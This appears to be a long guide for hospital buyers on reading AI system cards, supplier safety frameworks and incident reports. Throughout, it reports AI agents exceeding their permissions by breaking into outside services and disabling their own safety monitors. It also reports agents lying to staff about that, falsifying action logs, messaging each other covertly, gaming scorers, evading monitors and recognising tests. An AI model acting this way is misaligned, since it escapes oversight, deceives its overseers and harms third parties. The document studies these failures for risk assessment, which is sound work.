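OpenAI also told the models to sabotage a replica of its own systems and hide the evidence. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that were given only the model's reasoning. A sensitive monitor that was also given the model's actions caught nearly every case, but the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes didn't give the sabotage a high enough priority to alert the security team.

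This claim is well supported because different tests agree and OpenAI had good reason to prefer the opposite result. The more alarming findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. They give the hospital a reason to log what the agent does, including every record it opens, and not to rely on its explanations.

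The finding also makes one of the card's most impressive comparisons harder to interpret. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had both Astra and Sol write a new final turn for each. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) as seriously misaligned, for example for deleting stored data without asking. If the models were equally prone to serious misalignment, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. But OpenAI judged misalignment from the chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less, so some of the apparent improvement could be misalignment that the monitor missed. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, which should concern anyone who plans to give the agent access to a records system.

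In its launch post, OpenAI reports, with less supporting detail, that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. The card gives 55.4% for Sol at the highest reasoning setting. In this test, the model attempts very hard hacking exercises with an easier target nearby that it has no permission to attack. OpenAI built the test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July.

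Astra never attacked the planted target. OpenAI cautions in the card that this is limited evidence about other situations, because the test covers only two planted services. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same tendency differently and got a worse result. It simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, in some cases by creating false identities to get malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs. The hospital's vendor should therefore spell out what the agent must not touch, even where a person would find it obvious.

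### Models that recognise a test

A test result is a poor guide to everyday behaviour if the model can detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a nearly final version of Astra for three days. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

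One of Apollo's scenarios gave models a chance to falsify data in a simulated research task. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. But OpenAI reports in the card that Apollo does not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra recognised so many of the tests and the testing period was so short.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves in 2% of other runs. If it recognises half of the tests, the supplier will report a failure rate of 1%, half the true figure. Doubling Astra's rate in the falsification test would still leave it far below Sol's. The correction would have to be larger if the model recognised mainly the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, or if it recognised tests without mentioning it. Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than Sol does.

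In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Test awareness stated in the models' reasoning therefore doesn't explain Astra's lower count, though unstated awareness still might.

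Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's exercises, Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was fake, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly identifies them as simulated, the 60 attacks are weaker evidence of real danger. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their permitted limits. AISI is running more experiments on this.

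Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". A hospital should be wary of any low failure rate that is reported without an estimate of how often the model recognised that it was being tested.

### What the cards add, and what they omit

A system card can report tests that no customer could run. Suppliers can see a model's full reasoning, switch off its safeguards, test unfinished versions and replay thousands of their own staff's tasks. For example, Anthropic tested a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to see how well it could plan a covert influence campaign. The hospital could not have learned from its own use of Astra that the model had become better at evading OpenAI's monitors.

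The cards are much less informative about how suppliers made their models. OpenAI describes Astra's training data in one sentence, as diverse datasets that it filtered, among other things, to reduce personal information. The hospital can't tell from this whether its own records would go into the next model. OpenAI also says that its training penalises cheating, and that it is fairly confident it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. These statements are useful, but they don't describe what the scoring rewarded.

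According to the Astra card's short section on internal use, OpenAI encrypts saved copies of the model, monitors all of the model's internal tool use, and alerts staff who can stop a task. The section does not give the number of times staff have had to stop one. Anthropic describes its monitoring of internal use in the risk report, which also covers some unreleased models, so a customer interested in the supplier's own agents needs both the system card and the risk report. Cards contain many examples of safeguards failing in tests, but much less about failures in use.

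Most cards describe the model around the time of its release, but suppliers do correct them, so hospitals should check the change log. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, 19 days after launch because it had set up the original test incorrectly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The company had also trained on the public test questions, although its reported scores came from a separate set. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 corrects the wording of a commitment so that it covers only future "frontier models" above a certain capability, rather than all future frontier models. The change logs in these cards record changes to the document, so a customer needs another way to find out that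 the model has changed. The hospital should save a dated copy of any card it relies on.

### Candour and selection

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that an action can reveal a seller's hidden quality if taking it hurts bad sellers more than good ones. A candid system card may work this way. OpenAI reported that Astra is harder to monitor. Anthropic reported that, without the product's extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests in agent tests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Competitors can quote both findings, and a supplier with worse results would presumably be hurt more by being equally candid, so buyers have some reason to trust suppliers that publish bad news.

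The weakness in this argument is that a careless supplier can avoid having a bad result to disclose by never running the test. A supplier may also lose little by admitting a small problem if the admission makes the rest of the card more convincing. And in some places the law now requires suppliers to publish part of this information, so publishing it is weaker evidence of a supplier's character than if it were entirely voluntary.

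Suppliers also choose most of the tests, settings and comparisons. If a new model is no safer than the old one and the supplier runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A card that reported only the favourable results would be accurate but misleading. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complains that both Google and Anthropic named tests and then withheld the results.

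Tests can also stop being informative. Anthropic skipped some manual tests on Opus 4.8 because the more capable Mythos had already taken them, which thezvi found understandable but regrettable. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that by July Anthropic's models had reached the top of its autonomy tests, so the company had to decide by general impression.

The launch post is even more selective than the card. In the Opus 5.5 post, Anthropic describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. In the card's summary, Anthropic claims only that the model performed "similarly or better" on every prompt injection test it reports, and immediately adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. The hospital's agent reads letters from strangers, so the hospital needs to know which instructions those are.

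## Checking a supplier's safety policy and tracking its changes

A system card describes what a supplier did with one model, while a safety framework describes what the supplier will do with all its models, including ones it has not built yet. The hospital needs both because it will probably still depend on the same supplier several releases from now, and the card for today's model doesn't cover what the supplier will do if the next one turns out to be more dangerous.

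Twelve companies have published the safety frameworks they promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies, including Mistral, that made the same promise but had not published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba never made the promise.

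Frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, and most cover two to four kinds, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. The hospital is unlikely to find anything in them about patient records or wrong doses, but it may learn how the supplier protects its models from theft, how it supervises its own agents and who can stop a release.

### Turning a framework into a list

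Frameworks mix promises with background and general aims. The hospital can separate out the promises by giving each one a row in a table that records what triggers it, what the supplier will then do, who decides, the deadline, and what the supplier will publish.

The hospital can then mark each promise as binding, conditional or aspirational. A promise is binding if the supplier has left itself no stated way out, conditional if it depends on what competitors do or on the supplier's own judgement, and aspirational if it is only a goal. "Binding" describes only the wording, since the hospital can't enforce a promise unless it is in their contract.

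The verbs in a safety policy help show how firmly the supplier has committed itself. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change, puts "must", "will" and plain statements of current practice at the top of a scale, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "could", and finally "recommend". The wording of lists also matters. A supplier that promises to test for dangers "including" cyberattacks has promised to test for cyberattacks, but if it writes "such as", cyberattacks are only an example.

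The table below applies this method to part of version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

| What Anthropic will do | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | What it will publish | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the risks of its public models and its riskiest internal ones | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Every 3–6 months | A Risk Report, with some redactions | Binding |
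| Commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures | None | Not stated | About once a year | Not stated | Binding |
| Explain how a riskier internal model affects the latest Risk Report | Anthropic determines that the model poses significant extra risks | Anthropic | 30 days after it decides | A discussion in a system card or elsewhere | Conditional |
| Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | It has a very capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Not stated | Until it has the argument or loses its lead | Not stated | Conditional |
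| Log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems | A model that could greatly speed up AI research | Not stated | Not in the policy | Its progress | Aspirational |

The last row is the closest to the hospital's question about the supplier's own agents, and it shows that a customer cannot judge how firm a commitment is from the verb alone. Anthropic writes in the policy's main table that it "will" keep these logs but, according to a footnote, this column only summarises commitments from elsewhere. The logging plan is a goal in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments".

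### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: finding risks, measuring them, reducing them, and governing the people who make the decisions. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Phrases such as "may consider" lower the score. One researcher initially scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed every score.

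Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 21%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 16%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A framework that matched the best existing one on each criterion would score 54%, so suppliers could improve a good deal by copying one another.

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it will accept, because outsiders cannot measure terms like "severe" and "acceptable". The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Seven companies did not mention internal audit of AI risks. All twelve scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, so customers have reason to check who had the final say over any outside test summarised in a system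 card.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding comparison with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The ranking also depends heavily on how companies word their policies. Meta finished just above Google DeepMind because it made more explicit promises, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

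A good score doesn't show that a supplier keeps its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing test results. A good score also doesn't show that the promises are well designed, since a supplier can define a threshold clearly and still set it too high.

The hospital will learn more from the published reasoning than from the totals. For each company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues quote the relevant passage and explain the score, so the hospital can look up the few criteria that matter to it. It should also check which version of each policy they scored. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2, which the company replaced in February 2026.

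### How much suppliers say about their changes

When a supplier revises its framework, it may publish a list of changes, a blog post, or a marked-up copy known as a redline. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much a reader could learn from these accounts. The study covers twelve revisions by seven suppliers and 710 instances of a commitment. Zhu compared the old and new wording of each instance and counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequences, who was responsible, or what the supplier would disclose.

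Zhu then sorted the material changes by how the supplier had described them. Meta announced one clearly, writing in its change log that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve. In its change log it wrote only "adjusting the update cadence", without saying whether the cadence would be faster or slower, so Zhu counted the change as partially announced. OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access, leaving only an optional clause on outside testing. It did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its change log, so Zhu counted the change as silent.

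The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the supplier's account does not identify. It has a strict form, which counts partially announced changes as silent, and a lenient form, which does not:

- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

xAI published no account of its four revisions, so Zhu calculated the rates from the other eight. These contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The strict rate is therefore 252 ÷ 392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118 ÷ 392, or 30%.

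Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, although eight revisions are too few to be sure. Redlines did best because they show every edit. Zhu checked one of Anthropic's redlines in full and found that it marked all five material changes, including two that the company's written summaries had not clearly identified. But a redline doesn't show which edits matter, or whether they strengthen or weaken a promise.

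Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. When these are included, weakenings and removals make up about 48% of all material changes. Suppliers weakened old commitments while adding new ones, so the 75% doesn't show that frameworks became weaker overall.

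Suppliers were about as likely to mention a weakening of their safety policies as a strengthening, but more likely to describe a weakening vaguely. On the lenient measure, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. On the strict measure, the figures were 70% and 52%. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, but suggests that the people who write change logs may simply be keener to promote what is new.

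Zhu, the study's only author, wrote the rules for classifying changes. Claude models made by Anthropic, one of the suppliers in the study, did the first round of classification and all the independent checks. No other person classified the changes.

The models agreed well on which changes were material but less well on which ones the supplier had announced. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that suppliers leave most changes unclear is therefore much more reliable than any estimate of how many they omit altogether.

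Because there are only seven suppliers, one large revision can change the results considerably. The 64% figure excludes Anthropic's redlined revisions, and there is no comparable figure for other industries.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's version 3.0 was the largest revision in Zhu's study, with 86 material changes. Of these, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one, and 26 were additions.

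The best-known change was that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards could not keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 still requires a delay, but only in limited circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic made protection against theft by the most capable attackers, such as foreign governments, a recommendation for the whole industry. It also dropped a promise to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) if it could not secure them adequately. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and loosened only its promises about future ones.

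In return, Anthropic added the regular Risk Reports and the Roadmap. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and costs no more. Anthropic must now get outside review of a Risk Report, but only if the report covers a model capable of dramatically speeding up research and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic may not restrict what the reviewers publish, apart from confidential information. These rules partly fill a gap that Stelling and colleagues found in every framework.

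In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued that its old thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the planned safeguards alone. The new policy adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

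Critics feared that Anthropic's revision had made it easier to release a model with unacceptable risks. Williams and Freund share this concern, because a pause would have warned the public and governments much more strongly than a report in which the company admits high risk and justifies going ahead. They also worry that other suppliers will loosen their own promises without publishing more in exchange, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. But they came to see the revision more favourably, mainly because the Roadmap and Risk Reports make Anthropic more open about its plans and risks. They worried less than others did about the loss of the promise to pause, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to keep it.

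The old promise was always weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, concedes in a personal defence of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself. A hospital that had read the footnote would have marked the promise as conditional and been less surprised by the rewrite.

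Stelling and colleagues cite this revision as an example of a supplier explaining itself in public, but Zhu's figures show that the explanation did little to help readers learn exactly what had changed. Anthropic's 14,274-word account contained only three separate items, left 27 changes unmentioned and described another 31 only partially. For example, it gave the new schedule for Risk Reports but did not mention that Anthropic had dropped the fourfold increase in effective compute as a trigger for new tests. Anthropic had used that trigger to explain why Claude Opus 4.1 did not need new tests.

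In version 3.0, Anthropic also promises to record the differences from the previous version in the change log. The entry for version 3.0 describes a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. Anthropic provides redlines for the smaller updates before and after version 3.0, but not for the rewrite. A redline would probably have marked almost every line, so an itemised list of changes would have been more useful.

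Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, and its summaries of changes need careful reading. In May the company said it had revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". This appears to be the change that thezvi criticised for making the threshold harder to cross. A customer who read only the summary would not learn whether the revision had made the threshold easier or harder to cross.

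### A procedure for customers

One person at the hospital or its vendor can track a framework by repeating these steps every few months and whenever the supplier announces a revision.

1. **Save a copy under the date you downloaded it.** Version numbers are not enough. In 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a different text that was still labelled version 1.1, and the new wording narrowed the range of models it covered. Save any related policies too. Anthropic lists four versions of its separate compliance framework, but Zhu could obtain only the latest.

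2. **Compare the new text with the old one before you read the supplier's explanation.** Ordinary word-processing software can mark the differences. Go through your list of commitments and look for weaker verbs, missing numbers and items that have dropped out of lists. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold partly by AI progress speeding up to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. It later removed both the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. If the supplier has rewritten the whole document, a language model can help match old passages to new ones, but someone should check each match.

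3. **Look for missing promises elsewhere.** Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into its compliance framework without saying so in its account of the revision. Mark a commitment as moved only if the new wording is equally strong.

4. **Ask the supplier for an itemised list of changes.** For each one, the list should give the old wording, the new wording, the direction of the change and the reason for it. California already requires large suppliers to publish a justification for material changes, but a justification can leave out individual changes. The hospital will probably get a better response if it sends its own list and asks for corrections, since that is less work for the supplier. A vendor with many customers can ask on behalf of all of them.

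A hospital without time for this can start with the AI Policy Watchtower, run by the nonprofit Midas Project. It records edits to AI companies' policies, including some the companies did not announce. The hospital should still keep its own copies of the documents it relied on when it chose the supplier.

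## Reading incident reports

Safety frameworks and system cards describe controls that a supplier expects to work, but customers mostly find out whether they did when something goes wrong. The Astra card, for example, states that OpenAI monitors all of the model's internal tool use. On 6 October, about a month after the launch, an Astra agent on a coding job inside OpenAI removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then denied doing so to the programmer. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes this case and another from three days earlier, in which an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts meant for the security team. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app and treated this as permission to silence the alerts. OpenAI had also seen several agents launch software with monitoring switched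 off.

A customer who read only the card would not have suspected this gap. An incident report shows how well controls worked in a situation that the supplier didn't stage. The hospital can learn from a good report whether the monitoring worked, how long the supplier took to notice the problem, and whether somebody else noticed first. One incident isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and some incidents happen in tests with the usual safeguards switched off. But the hospital will rarely find better evidence about what the supplier's own agents can access and who reviews them.

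### Who noticed, and when

The table gives the main dates for six cases from 2026. Dashes mark gaps in the dates.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face: about 13 July; OpenAI: 19–20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face: 16 July; OpenAI: 21 July | The victim |
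| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | — | 10 September | — | — |
| Anthropic's models break into outside organisations | From April | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Events at Google | May | — | — | September | The press |
| Two OpenAI events rated "critical" | — | Months after the event | — | By 16 October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents weaken monitoring | 3 and 6 October | By 20 October | Internal jobs | 20 October | OpenAI |

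The case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is the closest to the hospital's position. The government learned of the access 84 days after it happened. A hospital that was not told for that long could not have changed its passwords, checked which records the agent had opened or warned its patients in the meantime. A contractual deadline for reporting incidents would have helped only if the supplier had itself detected the access.

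Google confirmed its events only after journalists had reported them, so customers can't tell whether they would otherwise have heard about them at all.

The Hugging Face case has by far the best public record. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with safeguards off, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. The agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to beat the test.

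Hugging Face found the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools and shut it down. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert reported agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and by the next day the investigation had led back to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted the five-day gap between the two announcements and predicted questions about liability and disclosure standards.

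OpenAI took eight days to notice that something was wrong after the break-in on 11 July, but its technical report, published on 26 August, describes signs going back to late May, nearly eight weeks before OpenAI noticed. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were passing messages, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken over the internal service they were using as a message board. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July.

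Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fairly summed this up as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI's security tools did raise alerts in June and July, but the people who saw them either didn't think them serious enough to stop the tests or didn't know what colleagues had seen in May. Customers should therefore ask whether the people who read a supplier's alerts understand them and have clear instructions to stop a run, because the supplier can truthfully claim to have monitoring even if they don't.

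### Two investigations of one break-in

Three outside researchers published their own account on the same day as OpenAI's report, which they had not seen before publication. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Two of the researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

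| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About five weeks | Six days at OpenAI's offices |
| Period covered | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, nearly all of it from 7 July |
| Evidence | Its own systems, staff and training records, including millions of past runs | About 1,300 agent transcripts with full reasoning, over 70,000 messages and files, talks with nine researchers |
| Not available | — | The main model, direct access to OpenAI's systems |
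| Out of scope | — | Causes in training, safeguards, extent of the breach, OpenAI's response and fixes |
| Last word on the text | OpenAI | The researchers, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The researchers took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They state that the text notes anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning and cut some context about how the main model was trained and used. The researchers also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

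A less obvious weakness is that the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, because they couldn't read a thousand very long transcripts in six days. Sol made errors that they caught only late, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and might have misled them on purpose without their noticing.

With those limits, Wijk and colleagues give the clearest account of the attack's scale. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and 5% on Sol, which customers can buy. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. OpenAI gives a consistent account and also reports that some agents refused.

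#### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI describes the agents as cheats who were looking for solutions to the test online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. The test asked each agent to break into a program and bring back a hidden code as proof. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the code without breaking in. But they believed the scorer would also read their records and fail any agent that had got the code that way, so they looked for a way to fool it.

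The gap is narrower in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report. OpenAI accepts there that many agents already had the right code and kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer. In both accounts, those agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the code, so those agents could have submitted it days earlier.

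The agent's goal matters a good deal to the hospital, because an agent trying to find an answer may take a shortcut, whereas one trying to satisfy a checker may tamper with the checker. If the vendor uses software to confirm that the hospital's agent sent each message, the vendor should keep the evidence somewhere the agent can't write to.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on whether the agents managed to falsify records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had falsified the record of its actions. All of these falsifications were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI, however, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. It may have meant attempts made during training, or a different set of logs. A customer who relies on OpenAI's logs should ask which it meant.

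#### What a customer learns from each

Only OpenAI could examine training, and its findings are unusually specific. In one exercise, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a high score, so the training reinforced the trick. This kind of cheating and the probing of systems the agents had no legitimate reason to access both became more common over the training runs that led to the main model. The Astra card's statement that training penalises cheating is much vaguer. Still, OpenAI's finding concerns a research model. OpenAI mentions that another model involved in the attacks on its internal systems came from the same family as Astra but differed in its later training. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the main model might have influenced products indirectly, for instance by generating training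 data.

The two accounts together expose a flaw in testing that no reader of a system card could have spotted. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method. If both figures are right, models must have got some correct answers by another method, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted them. A high score on a test like this may therefore partly reflect how good the model is at cheating.

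OpenAI's account is more informative about monitoring, mostly because the company admits a gap. Before July, it already used other models to read its agents' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work. But it did not run these monitors on the hacking tests, which were some of its riskiest work. Wijk and colleagues do not cover monitoring because the safeguards were outside their scope.

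OpenAI also reports that the agents' tendency to break into other systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software. This should reassure people who use ChatGPT, but OpenAI doesn't give a figure for agents like the hospital's, which run on a vendor's own instructions and software.

### Working through a report

These six checks take an hour or two for a long report and a few minutes for a short one. If the report concerns a service the hospital uses, the hospital should do any protective work before the checks. Hugging Face, for example, advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, which they could do long before anyone knew the cause.

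1. Write down the scope. Note the dates, models and systems that the report covers, and who chose them. Early accounts tend to be too narrow. OpenAI's post of 21 July named only Hugging Face as an outside victim. A week later the company added four accounts on four other services, plus a few more from other tests. The August report went back to the spring and included the attacks on OpenAI itself. As with cards and frameworks, save each version.

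2. Calculate the time to detection yourself. Start from the first sign that any employee saw, and not from the damage. Then look at what finally led to the discovery. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had found the activity internally, which was true of the alert on 19 July. But that alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. Without it, Hugging Face might still have traced the intrusion, because an OpenAI address had turned up in its investigation, but that would have been the victim's work.

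3. Look for a cause beyond the security hole. Closing the hole stops one route, but a persistent agent will look for others. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would deal with that. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so a complete explanation after three days deserves some suspicion. OpenAI admitted that it had no "satisfying explanation" for the October cases. That is more useful to a customer than a guess, provided that the company follows it up.

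4. Find out who decided that customers were safe. OpenAI states that the July events had no impact on its customers' data, although agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster and reached passwords for cloud services. This may well be right, but Wijk and colleagues did not check it. The hospital can ask, through its vendor, which systems OpenAI searched and whether any of them ever hold customers' files. It should also remember that a victim need not be a customer. The agents used login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally left in public, and copied private data from the site.

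5. Sort the changes into finished, under way and planned. Headings can mislead here. Under "Changes made", OpenAI lists a tool for halting tests across the company that it "is developing". More firmly, it announced that it now requires monitoring whenever an Astra-class model uses tools. The October cases suggest that agents could still get around this rule, or at least that OpenAI had not enforced it everywhere. OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A customer can ask a few months later how many severe alerts there have been and how many led to a pause.

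6. See whether anyone outside has tested the fix. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings and help identify improvements, which is not the same as trying to break the repaired system. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have caught the agents more than a day before the break-in. That is the result of its own test on past events, after it had tuned the monitors to detect this kind of behaviour. They may do worse on an incident that looks different.

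For the hospital's purposes, OpenAI's August report does well on the first three checks and poorly on the last. Most incident reports are much shorter, and a customer will often have to leave several answers blank. The customer can then ask the vendor for the missing answers.

### Why counting incidents is misleading

OpenAI disclosed many incidents in the autumn. *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) reported six new ones on 17 September, together with changes to how the company reports misaligned behaviour. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covered cases that involved financial, medical and government data. The two cases from early October followed. The hospital could naturally conclude that OpenAI is the most dangerous supplier.

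A supplier that publishes fewer incident reports may be safer, but customers can't tell from the number of reports. Suppose one supplier's agents cause 20 incidents a year, and the supplier finds and reports 80% of them. Another supplier's agents cause 60, and it finds and reports 10%. The first publishes 16 reports and the second publishes 6, so the supplier with three times as many incidents looks much safer. A supplier that never looks for incidents will publish nothing until a victim or a journalist discovers one.

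After July, OpenAI extended its monitoring to much more of its research and searched millions of old runs for misbehaviour, so its disclosures would have risen in the autumn even if the agents had behaved no worse than before. But it took months to discover or disclose the two cases it rated critical. A customer can give the company credit for searching old runs and still conclude that its monitoring was poor when the incidents happened.

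How a supplier's incidents became public is more informative than how many there were. If the supplier usually finds and discloses them itself, its monitoring and candour are probably both working to some extent. If they usually come to light through victims and the press, at least one of the two isn't working. This is a rough guide, because each supplier has only a handful of public cases.

Detection times are a fairer measure, but they are also biased. Recent incidents always seem to have been found quickly, because the ones that take longer to find are still missing from the record. OpenAI disclosed the October cases within 17 days, compared with months for the older critical ones, but this difference may overstate its progress. If another agent did something in October that OpenAI won't discover until spring, nobody can count it yet.

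Customers most need to know how much activity lies behind the reports. Ten incidents in a million monitored agent runs would be very different from ten in a thousand. Suppliers could publish the number of runs, the share they monitored and the number of serious alerts without revealing much about their methods. OpenAI's Astra card gives similar figures for a sample of coding tasks.

Buyers can make the bias in incident reports worse. If a hospital drops any supplier that reports an incident, it rewards suppliers that don't look for incidents. It makes more sense to penalise suppliers for giving late notice, repeating the same failure, or hiding an incident.

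### What incident databases miss

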